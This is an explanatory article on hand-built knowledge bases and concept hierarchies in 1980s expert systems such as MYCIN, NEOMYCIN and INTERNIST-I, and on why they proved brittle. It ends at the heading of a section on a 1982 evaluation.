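# Hand-built ontologies and knowledge bases in 1980s expert systems: why hierarchical concept structures proved brittle

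## What expert systems were and what "brittle" means

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying an inference procedure to explicitly written knowledge. Researchers in the United States built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly for chemistry and medicine, and companies in several countries adopted the method in the 1980s. A typical system prompted its user for details of a case, such as a patient with a suspected infection, worked through hundreds of rules and printed a recommendation. People supplied nearly all the knowledge by hand. A specialist explained how to do the job, and a programmer turned the explanation into statements a computer could use.

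In *Research on Expert Systems*, Buchanan (1981) wrote that an expert system should do a useful task, perform nearly as well as a human expert, and reason in a way that someone familiar with the problem could follow. The last requirement ruled out statistical pattern-recognition programs. Buchanan noted that they did well on many important problems, but that people learned little from going back over their algebra. The knowledge in an expert system had to be in a form that a specialist could read and correct.

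### Knowledge base and inference engine

The knowledge base stores facts, rules and concepts, and the inference engine is the program that applies them to a particular case. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers. In it, Peter Hart, who had worked on a mineral-prospecting system called PROSPECTOR, explains that the knowledge base contains assertions, not procedures, and that the engine operates on those assertions.

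In practice a team could reuse an engine with a different knowledge base. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Edward Feigenbaum (1977) recounted how members of his group at Stanford University built PUFF, a program for interpreting breathing tests at a medical centre in San Francisco. They took MYCIN, the group's existing program for advising on infections, kept its engine and replaced its rules about infectious disease with 55 rules about lungs. They drew those rules from 100 cases and tested the result on 150 others. PUFF and the expert agreed in roughly 90 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the disease and on how close a match in severity counted as agreement. The work took under 50 hours with the expert and under 20 person-weeks of engineering. Agreement with an expert does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, but the speed of the work was a good reason to keep the engine and change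 the knowledge. Stanford researchers later packaged MYCIN's engine separately as EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN", and the software trade came to call an engine without a knowledge base a shell.

The split also addressed a practical problem. Buchanan wrote that a knowledge base for an open-ended subject grows by iteration and refinement, not by one bulk transfer of facts. The Stanford group had learned this from DENDRAL, an earlier chemistry program. They rewrote large parts of it several times as its chemical knowledge changed, and eventually moved its knowledge of one laboratory instrument into rules that they could change one by one.

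### Rules, hierarchies and the people who wrote them

Those rules were production rules, if-then statements that add a conclusion or trigger an action when their conditions hold. Feigenbaum gave Rule 85 from MYCIN as an example. Under this rule, if an organism comes from a blood culture, is gram-negative (a reaction to a laboratory stain) and is rod-shaped, and the patient's defences are weak, then there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.6, that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

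The rules in an expert system refer to concepts, which can be organized in a hierarchy. A concept hierarchy, or taxonomy, orders categories from general to specific and connects them with is-a links. An is-a link, such as "a bacterium is an organism", means that everything in the first category also belongs to the second. A frame is a single record of what a program holds about one concept, divided into named slots. *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) gives a child's birthday party as an example of a situation that a frame could represent, with slots that might hold the guests and the presents. Minsky also wanted frames to include expectations about what happens next and instructions for what to do when those expectations fail.

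"Ontology" now usually means an explicit, formal account of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, used the word more simply, for the set of entities that a program's variables range over. MYCIN's ontology in this sense included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Strictly speaking, it also left out patients, because MYCIN asked many questions about the current patient but could not compare one patient's infection with another's. McCarthy concluded that it would be difficult to modify the program to learn from its experience. Choices about what to include, made before anyone wrote a rule, limited what the rules could express.

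Many of these choices fell to the knowledge engineer, who interviews an expert and writes the answers in formal terms, as Feigenbaum's colleagues did with a lung physiologist for PUFF. Feigenbaum traced the name to 1968, when the British researcher Donald Michie called work on DENDRAL "epistemological engineering" and Feigenbaum shortened the phrase. The name came into general use only around 1975, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*.

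Expert systems differed in how much they relied on rules and how much on descriptions of concepts. At the Computer History Museum meeting, Mark Fox of Carnegie Mellon University recalled two parallel lines of research around 1970, one emphasising rules for reasoning and the other precise descriptions of things, such as a car or a chair. The second led over time to description logics, formal languages for defining concepts. Many builders combined the two approaches. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, found rules, networks and frames mixed together in some of the earliest systems. When an expert system failed, therefore, it takes a closer look to tell whether its hierarchy or its rules were at fault.

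Buchanan wrote that once a team commits itself to a framework such as a hierarchy of objects, experts will inevitably find relations that are difficult to express in it. A clever programmer can always find some way to encode what the expert wants, but each such fix makes the knowledge base less uniform, and a knowledge base full of them soon becomes unmanageable.

### From DENDRAL to the slump

People disagree about which program was the first expert system. Shadbolt listed the contenders as MYCIN, DENDRAL and MACSYMA, a mathematics program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. DENDRAL, begun in 1965, worked out which chemical structures could have produced a set of readings from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and measures them. It started as a study of scientific induction, as the AI pioneer Allen Newell pointed out, and was regarded as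 an expert system only once that concept emerged.

DENDRAL became famous for the claim that a program's ability comes from specialist knowledge, whereas much of the earlier AI research had looked for powerful general methods of problem solving. *On Generality of Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1971), which began as a talk in 1968, argued for this claim. By 1977 Feigenbaum had a slogan for it, "in the knowledge is the power", and some striking cases to support it. In one hard problem, DENDRAL's knowledge of mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. When the group added data from a second kind of instrument and a simple theory for interpreting them, only the correct structure remained.

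This way of getting performance produced narrow systems, as Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford acknowledged: "The experts usually are specialists". DENDRAL, which worked from instrument data, rivalled human experts only on the few families of molecules for which chemists had supplied specialist knowledge. Because this narrowness was a design choice, it would be unfair to count it on its own as a defect.

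MYCIN followed in the 1970s. It grew out of Edward Shortliffe's doctoral work at Stanford and advised doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis. By Buchanan's count, it held about 450 rules and another 500 to 1,000 facts. The group tested it on ten meningitis cases. Eight experts from outside Stanford judged its treatment recommendations alongside those of seven Stanford physicians and a student, and the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing which came from a computer. MYCIN's recommendations received 52 of 80 possible approvals, compared with 50 for the best physician and 24 for the student. MYCIN's score was far from perfect, and its lead over the infectious disease experts was too small to be meaningful, but it did about as well as they did on the kind of cases its builders had planned for. Over roughly the same years, INTERNIST-I, a far broader medical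 program, grew to cover about 500 diagnoses in internal medicine.

Expert systems succeeded commercially with XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders for its VAX computers into complete, workable configurations. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, the first release had 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold shells, consultancy and special-purpose workstations.

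Governments also invested after Japan announced its Fifth Generation computing project in 1981. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) puts the Japanese budget at $500 million. The American Strategic Computing Initiative followed at about $1 billion, the European ESPRIT programme at $1.5 billion over five years and Britain's Alvey programme at $500 million. These programmes funded much besides expert systems, so the sums reflect enthusiasm for computing as much as for hand-written rules.

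The systems that people put to use were often modest. Shadbolt quotes the Edinburgh researcher Alan Bundy, who in 1987 described the typical British success as a fault-finding program for one piece of hardware, with fewer than 100 rules, running on a personal computer. Of six landmark systems Shadbolt reviewed, four had never got past the prototype. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik had already complained in *Expert Systems* (1986) of "unrealistic expectations about the state of the art" and contrasted them with case studies of real projects.

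Two projects of the period differed widely in scope. Garvan ES1, in Sydney, only interpreted thyroid hormone tests for a hospital laboratory. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, in the United States, was an attempt to write down the everyday knowledge that specialist systems lacked.

By the end of the decade the boom was over, largely because companies could not staff and maintain the systems they had bought. Talk of expert systems declined in the 1990s even faster than talk of AI in general, and people in the field called the period an AI winter. Hand-built concept hierarchies remained in use after the boom. SNOMED CT, a terminology that health services use to record diagnoses and clinical findings, still relies on is-a links and formal definitions.

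### The two parts of brittleness

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, made the standard complaint about expert systems in a 1983 lecture, while the boom was still growing. He granted that they often did very impressive work in their specialities, but said they were "brittle" because hardly any had the common sense of an ordinary person. By "brittle" he meant that they were hard to extend "beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers" and that most of them failed to recognise their own limitations.

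A system is difficult to extend when changing it takes its maintainers a lot of work. McCarthy's example was Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the Stanford group had finished MYCIN. Someone would have had to add the disease and its bacterium by hand, along with every later test and antibiotic. Such additions were slow. Buchanan cited Michie's estimate that one system's knowledge base grew by about two rules a week, once its builders had found and corrected the errors, and thought MYCIN's rate was comparable.

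Feigenbaum had claimed nearly the reverse, that rules of the right size give a team great flexibility to add, remove or change knowledge. His evidence was that chemists had extended DENDRAL's knowledge base "smoothly and easily", mostly by themselves, with one major reprogramming effort in nine years. The group undertook that effort so that the program could handle ring-shaped molecules, which its existing structure generator could not produce. Buchanan reported a similar obstacle a few years later. The generator described molecules as flat diagrams of atoms and bonds, and adding even some three-dimensional information was "a task of great magnitude". New facts were fairly easy to add if they fitted the existing vocabulary, but facts that needed a new vocabulary could require rebuilding part of the program. McCarthy was describing this second kind of extension, so his account can be reconciled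 with Feigenbaum's.

Failure to recognise limits shows up when a program is being used rather than modified. A user enters a case that the designers did not plan for, and the program gives advice as though the case were ordinary. MYCIN, for example, when given a case of cholera, prescribed an antibiotic and nothing else. Two years before McCarthy's lecture, Buchanan had listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" among current shortcomings, explaining that the programs offered little guidance about whether a new problem was suitable for them.

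A system can have one fault without the other. When a user typed the name of a bacterium that MYCIN did not have, the program displayed "unrecognized response". MYCIN's scope was too narrow to help a doctor whose patient had Legionnaires' disease, but the response was safe because the program gave no advice based on a name it could not interpret. Conversely, a program whose rule base was easy to enlarge would still have no record of where its competence stopped. High maintenance costs are therefore evidence only that a system is hard to extend, and confident wrong answers are evidence only that it fails to recognize its limits.

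McCarthy's definition of brittleness is also separable from his explanation of it. He blamed missing common sense, and he doubted that production rules could supply it, because a rule holds a fact only as part of one procedure. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to work out why they heard nothing. A rule written for making a noise doesn't help with the other two. Because this argument is about rules, it leaves open how much of the trouble came from the hierarchies, or from the slow work of getting knowledge out of experts.

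McCarthy was also unsure whether MYCIN itself needed common sense. When asked after the lecture, he said that the physician was supposed to provide it, and that whether the program must have it too was "not clear in the Mycin case". On that view, the harm a brittle program can do depends partly on its user. A doctor who knows what MYCIN leaves out will look elsewhere for the rest of the treatment, but someone who takes the printed advice as complete has no warning that anything is missing.

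## Rules in MYCIN and the concept hierarchy hidden inside them

Nominally, MYCIN had hardly any concept hierarchy. Its builders wanted to test whether if-then rules alone could support expert medical reasoning, as they recall in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book on the project. They had kept much of DENDRAL's chemistry in ordinary program code, but they put all of MYCIN's medical inferences into rules. The conditions of those rules still contained pieces of a disease hierarchy, which became apparent when a member of the group tried to use the rules for teaching.

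### How a consultation worked

Each condition in a MYCIN rule tests a fact made up of an object, an attribute and a value. In Rule 85, for example, one condition tests whether the organism's shape is "rod". MYCIN stored its rules as Lisp code and could translate them into slightly stilted English because every test came with a sentence pattern.

MYCIN stored the facts about a patient in a context tree, which Shortliffe describes in *Details of the Consultation System*. The patient was at the top. Below were any cultures taken, which are samples in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria, then the organisms that grew in each culture, then any drugs the doctor was already giving against each organism. Rule 124, for example, is about an organism, but one of its conditions is that the site of the culture is the throat. Organisms don't have sites, so MYCIN went up the tree to the culture that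 the organism came from. The tree held facts about one patient, not about how diseases are related. Its links recorded that an organism came from a culture, not that one was a kind of the other, so it was not a concept hierarchy.

MYCIN chose its questions by backward chaining, starting from the desired conclusion and working back to the facts that would settle it. Every consultation was an attempt to apply a single goal rule, Rule 92, which recommended treatment if some organism required it and the program had also considered organisms that the cultures may have missed. MYCIN then looked up the rules that could conclude that an organism required treatment. One of them depended on whether the organism was causing significant disease, and a rule about significance depended on whether the culture came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule could work out where a culture came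 from, so the program asked the doctor. For laboratory results, such as an organism's identity, it asked the doctor first and used rules only if the doctor did not know.

MYCIN checked a rule's conditions in the order they were written and abandoned the rule as soon as one failed. Shortliffe called this order "highly important", because a well-chosen early condition spared the doctor needless questions. The rules were meant to be independent. Van Melle wrote in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* that people could add, delete or modify them "without drastically affecting the overall performance of the system".

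### Certainty factors

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each fact and to nearly every rule. This number ranges from −1, meaning a statement is definitely false, to +1, meaning it is definitely true. A value of 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence balances out.

MYCIN calculated the certainty of a rule's conclusion by multiplying the lowest certainty among the rule's conditions by the rule's weight. Shortliffe gives the example of an organism that is certainly gram-negative (1.0), probably a rod (0.8) and perhaps aerobic, meaning that it grows in oxygen (0.6). A rule that needs all three conditions and has a weight of 0.8 then supports its conclusion with a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If any condition had a certainty of 0.2 or less, MYCIN treated it as false and did not apply the rule.

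When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive certainties X and Y, MYCIN combined them as follows:

CF = X + Y(1 − X)

Suppose a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids, which weaken the immune system, and is also an alcoholic. One rule gives *E. coli* a weight of 0.4 because of the steroids, and another gives it 0.2 because of the alcoholism. If all the conditions are certain, the combined value is 0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52. The second rule adds a fifth of the difference between 0.4 and 1, which represents certainty, and the result is the same whichever rule runs first.

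The encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model* describes the model as the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems. Ten rules worth 0.2 each bring a conclusion to 0.89, whether they draw on ten independent findings or on ten descriptions of the same one. The weights are also hard to interpret because, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the Stanford book, most of them mix the likelihood of a conclusion with the harm of missing it. MYCIN's rule for burn patients favoured *Pseudomonas* partly because that infection is often fatal and resists common antibiotics, so a reader could not tell from the weight alone how much of it reflected frequency and how much reflected danger.

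MYCIN's choice of treatment did not depend heavily on the exact rule weights. In 1979 William Clancey, a student on the project, and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases with all the weights rounded to coarser scales. When they rounded to steps of 0.2, MYCIN's list of likely organisms changed in three cases, but its treatment changed in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three, probably because one drug often works against many organisms.

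Rounding every weight at once tests the rules less severely than letting an outsider add one. In 1976, while Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules, his colleague Jan Aikins wondered in an email whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without harming the performance of the rest. Yu had given many of his rules weights of 0.2 or less, too weak to count alone but meant to add up. Clancey objected that he doubted anyone could weigh the fact behind such a rule independently of everything else about the patient, which would mean the meningitis rules were less independent than they looked.

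### The test of MYCIN's meningitis advice

Yu's rules nevertheless did well in the blinded test of 1979, which Yu, Fagan and colleagues reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. An earlier trial on blood infections had been difficult to interpret because the judges were not blinded and disagreed about the best treatment. This time, a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN and the Stanford prescribers worked from the same written summaries, and the outside judges rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

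| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (% of 80) | Cases where most judges approved (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65 | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists (range) | 42.5–62.5 | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30 | 1 | 3 |

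The doctors who treated the patients avoided misses partly by prescribing heavily. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN prescribed more selectively, sometimes too selectively for the judges. In each of the three cases where it lacked majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the judges wanted a combination.

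Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases were few. The cases were summaries of old records, and the group had intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. The judges saw only the prescriptions, so the test could not show whether anyone else could understand or change the rules.

### What Clancey found in the rules

Clancey ran into that question while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986), he recounts a session about a 34-year-old patient. The student suggested *Neisseria meningitidis* as the cause, citing the patient's age. GUIDON answered that the age was not evidence for this, although MYCIN had a rule linking ages from 15 to 55 with that organism. The rule had other conditions that the program had not yet settled, and nothing in it marked age as the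 condition that pointed to *Neisseria*.

To find out what was missing, Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, went through the rules asking what each condition was for. Rule 535, which he called the alcoholic rule, has five conditions:

1. The infection that requires treatment is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
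4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If they all hold, there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

Only the last condition is medical evidence for these two organisms. Conditions 1 to 3 describe when the rule applies, but they also control the order of the consultation. Because the program tests conditions in order, it first determines whether the patient has meningitis, then whether the meningitis is bacterial, and only then considers particular bacteria. About 40 rules open the same way. Together they contain a disease hierarchy, from infection through meningitis and bacterial meningitis to single organisms, and a strategy of searching it from the top down. The group had not written down either one separately. According to Clancey, the knowledge base did not state anywhere that *E. coli* is a bacterium. MYCIN did have a list of bacterial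 names, but Shortliffe presents it as a way to avoid repeating them in several places.

Condition 4 is there to stop the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. It rests on a social assumption, although it looks like a medical fact about adults.

The rule omits its causal explanation, which is that alcoholism can allow organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs and also lowers the patient's resistance to infection. Clancey had to supply this explanation separately, in a small demonstration program.

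A second author editing the rule might take it for the simple list of requirements that it appears to be. Being over 17 has nothing to do with how alcohol affects the lungs, so this author might delete condition 4. The rule would still give the same conclusions for adults, but MYCIN might then ask whether a four-year-old drinks alcohol. The author might also move condition 5 to the top because it seems the most important. The logic would be unchanged, but if this rule is the first of the 40 to run, the program will ask about alcohol before it has worked out whether the meningitis is bacterial.

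Some conditions could be reordered without harm. Van Melle describes a preview step in which MYCIN discarded a rule if any of its conditions was already known to be false. The program asked for the patient's age near the start, so swapping conditions 4 and 5 should make no difference. But the editor would need to know about the preview step to predict this, and that step does not appear in the rule.

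Clancey also found that the meaning of some terms had drifted. Rule authors had used "significance" to mean both evidence of an infection and a culture free of contamination, because either one helped them reach the conclusion they wanted. MYCIN's advice could still be correct, but the rules became vague and harder to modify. When Clancey rebuilt the knowledge base, he needed many hours with the original authors to work out what their conditions were for.

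The missing reasons also limited MYCIN's advice. One rule prohibited giving tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide to break the rule when the infection might kill the child. MYCIN had the rule but not the reason for it, so it had no basis for making an exception.

Nothing was obviously wrong with the hierarchy itself, since bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis. This failure came from the rule format, which used one kind of statement for taxonomy, strategy, social assumptions and medical evidence, with no labels to tell them apart. Clancey nevertheless thought the uniform format had perhaps been an important asset, because it let the group build and test a program quickly when little was known about how experts reason. *Major Lessons from This Work* similarly concludes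 that undifferentiated rules were good enough for high performance, but that a knowledge base would be easier to build and maintain if the kinds of knowledge were kept separate.

### NEOMYCIN

Clancey fixed this by reorganizing MYCIN into NEOMYCIN, which had an explicit disease taxonomy. He put the strategy into meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. Randall Davis had already written some for MYCIN, but they were tied to particular diseases. For a pelvic abscess, one of them put rules mentioning a family of bacteria called enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning gram-positive rods. The meta-rule did not include the principle behind this order, which was to consider common causes first, and every other infection would have needed its own meta-rule.

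NEOMYCIN's meta-rules name no diseases. One is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks in the taxonomy for entries labelled as unusual causes and finds gram-negative rods, enterobacteriaceae and listeria. It adds them to its list of hypotheses and investigates each in turn. A shortage of white blood cells would be relevant to gram-negative rods, but the program first checks whether the patient's defences are weakened for any reason, much as a physician would. An author can now add an unusual cause by placing it in the taxonomy with the right label, without copying opening conditions from other rules.

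Clancey also added diseases that a doctor might confuse with meningitis. MYCIN worked through every possibility from the top down, which was adequate for the small set of diseases it covered, but he considered this unrealistic for diagnosis in general. NEOMYCIN could group competing diseases by features such as the organ involved or the speed of progression, then ask a question that would distinguish them. He later removed the medical knowledge and kept the diagnostic procedure as a reusable shell, HERACLES.

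The repair was incomplete. Clancey reviewed several expert systems, including his own, and found that none represented the causal or statistical reasons behind its rules. Some of NEOMYCIN's strategy also remained implicit in the order of its meta-rules. He recognized that the new design required more of the specialist, who had to become "a taxonomist of his own knowledge" and would probably need considerable help.

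### Heuristic classification

In *Heuristic Classification*, Clancey (1985) analysed a dozen expert systems, ten of them built from rules, and found the same pattern of reasoning in subjects as different as infections, aircraft structures and library books. He called this pattern heuristic classification. MYCIN's reasoning about a low white blood cell count illustrates its three steps.

The program first abstracts the data, replacing specific facts with more general ones. A white blood cell count below 2,500 in an adult is low, a low count is leukopenia, leukopenia is a form of immunosuppression, and an immunosuppressed patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. The program then matches this description to a class of solutions, in this case gram-negative infections, which compromised hosts tend to get. Finally, it narrows the class to a specific infection, such as *E.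 coli*. MYCIN's own rule went directly from the blood count to the organisms, and its vocabulary did not include "leukopenia".

The middle step, the match, is the heuristic one. Abstraction and refinement mostly move up and down within a hierarchy, whereas the match crosses from a hierarchy of patients to one of diseases. GRUNDY, a program that recommended books, made a similar match between readers and books. It could safely infer that a judge was educated. It could also infer this about someone who watched no television, but that was a guess, as was the step from educated people to books with intelligent main characters.

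Builders usually treated the abstractions as certain and chose their thresholds accordingly. The match between the two taxonomies is uncertain because it skips intermediate causes, which people may not understand or be able to observe, and which may not hold for a particular patient. A knowledge base could therefore have two good taxonomies and still give bad advice because of the links between them.

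Heuristic classification also requires the builders to list all the possible solutions in advance, a limit that better links cannot remove. Clancey pointed out that the right answer may not be on the list. The program tries to match the data to the solutions it has and does not construct a new one. DENDRAL, by contrast, assembled candidate molecules from their parts, so its builders did not have to list each one beforehand.

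MYCIN's list contained 120 organisms. Rules linked only 25 of them directly to evidence, and the program reached the others through tables or earlier cultures. *Major Lessons from This Work* calculates that if MYCIN treated for the six most likely organisms in each case, it could in principle choose among about a billion combinations, all drawn from the same 120 organisms. If a patient's infection was caused by an organism not on the list, the program could at best find no convincing match, and at worst select a listed organism that happened to fit the same findings.

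## INTERNIST-I and diseases that belong in more than one category

INTERNIST-I had far more possible diagnoses than MYCIN, and its builders organized them in an explicit hierarchy. Jack Myers, a University of Pittsburgh physician, began the project in the early 1970s with the computer scientist Harry Pople. Randolph Miller joined them in 1973 as a medical student. They aimed to cover all of internal medicine. In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) estimated that the knowledge base had taken 15 person-years of work. By then it held over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, which include symptoms, test results and facts from the patient's history.

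Pople and Myers's first program searched a detailed network of causes and effects in the body for a single explanation of everything wrong with the patient. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that the program's running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and that it could not settle on an answer if the patient had two diseases or one irrelevant finding. Because of these problems, Pople and Myers cut out most of the causal detail and turned to a tree of diseases.

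### What the tree was for

The tree started with organ systems such as the liver, lungs and kidneys, and divided each into narrower categories until it reached single diseases, each of which had exactly one place. Acute viral hepatitis, for example, was a hepatocellular infection (an infection of the liver cells), which came under diffuse hepatic parenchymal disease, then hepatic parenchymal disease, then diseases of the liver and bile ducts.

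The builders wanted the tree to supply differential diagnoses, which are lists of diseases that could each explain the same problem. A doctor can work through such a list by elimination. If a patient must have one of three diseases and tests rule out two, the doctor can diagnose the third without a liver biopsy to confirm it. This reasoning is safe only if the list is complete and its members exclude one another. Many patients have several diseases at once, so the program had to determine which diseases were alternatives and which could coexist. Miller and colleagues expected to tell them apart by the tree's branches. If several infections of the liver cells were possible, for example, they would form one list.

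Early experience with the program changed the builders' minds. Infectious mononucleosis infects the liver cells, but it is also an infectious disease of the lymph nodes, and the tree allowed it in only one of these categories. The builders put it with the lymph node diseases, so a list of liver infections drawn from the tree would have omitted it. If a patient had mononucleosis, a program working by elimination from that list could have ruled out every infection but one and wrongly diagnosed that one.

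Alcoholic hepatitis posed a different problem because it varies from patient to patient. In one patient the main feature may be cholestasis, a blockage in the flow of bile, and in another it may be the death of many liver cells.

Giving each disease several parents would work for mononucleosis, which always belongs to both categories, but it would not fully solve the problem of alcoholic hepatitis, which only sometimes blocks bile flow. An is-a link to "cholestatic disease" would wrongly imply that every case is cholestatic. Without the link, the program would overlook alcoholic hepatitis in the patients whose bile flow is blocked.

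Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, described how this affected diagnosis. A patient with jaundice, itching, pale stools and a high level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase has a fairly typical pattern of cholestasis. The tree's cholestasis category correctly listed the diseases that usually appear in that form, but only those, and a doctor treating this patient would also need to consider diseases placed elsewhere. Alcoholic hepatitis was under inflammation of the liver cells, and primary biliary cirrhosis, which damages the bile ducts, was under fibrosis of the liver.

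Pople and Miller and colleagues gave examples showing that the tree sometimes produced a bad list, but they did not measure how often this happened.

The tree kept a smaller role as shorthand. If every disease in a category could cause a finding, the builders could attach the finding to the category once. The program then treated the category as a single hypothesis until evidence distinguished its members.

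### Disease profiles and points

The disease profile became the main unit of the knowledge base. Each profile listed the findings that doctors had reported in patients with one disease, about 85 on average. Myers included a finding only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had seen themselves.

Each finding in a disease's profile had two numbers. Its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding suggested that disease over others. Its frequency, from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease had the finding. A third number, import, was the same for all diseases and ranged from 1, for a finding that a doctor can easily disregard, to 5, for one that a final diagnosis must explain. The frequencies came from published cases, but the evoking strengths were mostly the judgement of Myers and other senior doctors.

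The program converted these numbers into points on steeply rising scales:

| Value | Evoking strength (finding present and in the profile) | Frequency (finding in the profile but absent) | Import (finding present but not in the profile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has a history of chronic alcoholism, jaundice, a fever, a moderately enlarged liver and spider angiomata, which are small clusters of widened blood vessels in the skin. The patient's appetite is normal. The published profile of alcoholic hepatitis gives this score:

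| Finding | Number used | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcoholism | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Spider angiomata | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Moderately enlarged liver | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Fever | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| No loss of appetite | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| **Total** | | **14** |

The profile for alcoholic hepatitis does not include a massively enlarged spleen, and Myers gives that finding an import of 5 in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*. If the patient also had this finding, the program would subtract 40 points, for a total of −26. The negative score would not rule out alcoholic hepatitis, because the program compared scores and ignored their absolute size. Any competing diagnosis that also failed to explain the spleen would lose the same 40 points.

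Myers warned that omissions from a disease's profile were especially troublesome, because if the builders forgot to list a finding, the program treated it as evidence against the disease whenever a patient had it.

The scoring also counted related findings as though they were independent, a weakness it shared with MYCIN's certainty factors. Conjugated bilirubin in the blood and bilirubin in the urine each added 10 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, although people with the first usually have the second. Miller and colleagues found that this unfairly favored the most common explanation for a group of findings.

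### How the program decided which diseases compete

The program still needed lists of alternatives, so Pople replaced the tree's branches with a rule that built a new list for each patient. Let U(A) be the set of the patient's findings that disease A leaves unexplained. Diseases A and B are competitors if

U(A) ⊆ U(B) or U(B) ⊆ U(A)

Two diseases compete if together they explain no more than one of them explains alone. Otherwise the patient might have both.

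Suppose a patient has jaundice, an enlarged liver, a fever and swollen lymph nodes. A liver disease explains everything except the lymph nodes. A lymph node disease explains the nodes and the fever, but not the jaundice or the enlarged liver. Neither set of unexplained findings contains the other, so the program treats the two diseases as ones the patient may have together. If the profile of mononucleosis includes all four findings, mononucleosis leaves none unexplained. The empty set is a subset of every set, so mononucleosis competes with both of the other diseases, wherever it sits in the tree.

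The program built its list around the disease with the highest score. If that disease had no competitors, or led the nearest one by at least 90 points, the program accepted it. The builders chose 90 because it was slightly more than the 80 points awarded for a finding that occurs in only one disease. If the lead was smaller, the program asked the user more questions. When five or more diseases were within 45 points of the leader, it asked about common findings whose absence would eliminate some of them. When there were two to four, it asked about findings that would separate their scores.

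After accepting a diagnosis, the program set aside all the findings that the diagnosis explained and started again on the rest. It gave extra points to diseases linked to the one it had just accepted, such as a known complication. It could not withdraw a diagnosis that later evidence contradicted.

Sherman (1981), in a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the practice of comparing scores. He wrote versions of INTERNIST-I and another diagnostic program, the Present Illness Program, that used the same data on birth defects. The Present Illness Program accepted any diagnosis whose score passed a fixed threshold. By Pople's account, the INTERNIST version named the correct syndrome in 34 of 35 cases and named none in the other. The Present Illness version named the correct syndrome in 30 cases, though in one of these it also named an incorrect one. It named only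 an incorrect syndrome in one case and nothing in four. The differences in wrong and missing answers were not statistically significant, but the cases suggest why comparing scores helps. Children with birth defects often have stray findings or lack expected ones, which can keep the right diagnosis below a fixed threshold even when it scores well above its rivals.

Profiles also made it fairly simple to add a disease. A new disease needed a list of findings and links, and its place in the tree did not determine its competitors. A typical profile still took two to four weeks of full-time reading. The INTERNIST-I team first added Legionnaires' disease, McCarthy's example of a gap in MYCIN, from scattered case reports. Myers reviewed the profile from scratch in 1980, after larger studies had appeared.

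Diseases that can affect many organs did not fit the new scheme well. A single profile for lupus, for example, would be very long and would have an advantage over diseases of one organ. Myers divided lupus into parts, so that lupus of the kidney competed with other kidney diseases and lupus of the brain with other brain diseases. He connected each part to the parent disease with a special link. The builders no longer used a fixed tree to choose which diseases competed, but they still had to decide where one disease ended and another began.

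### The 1982 evaluation

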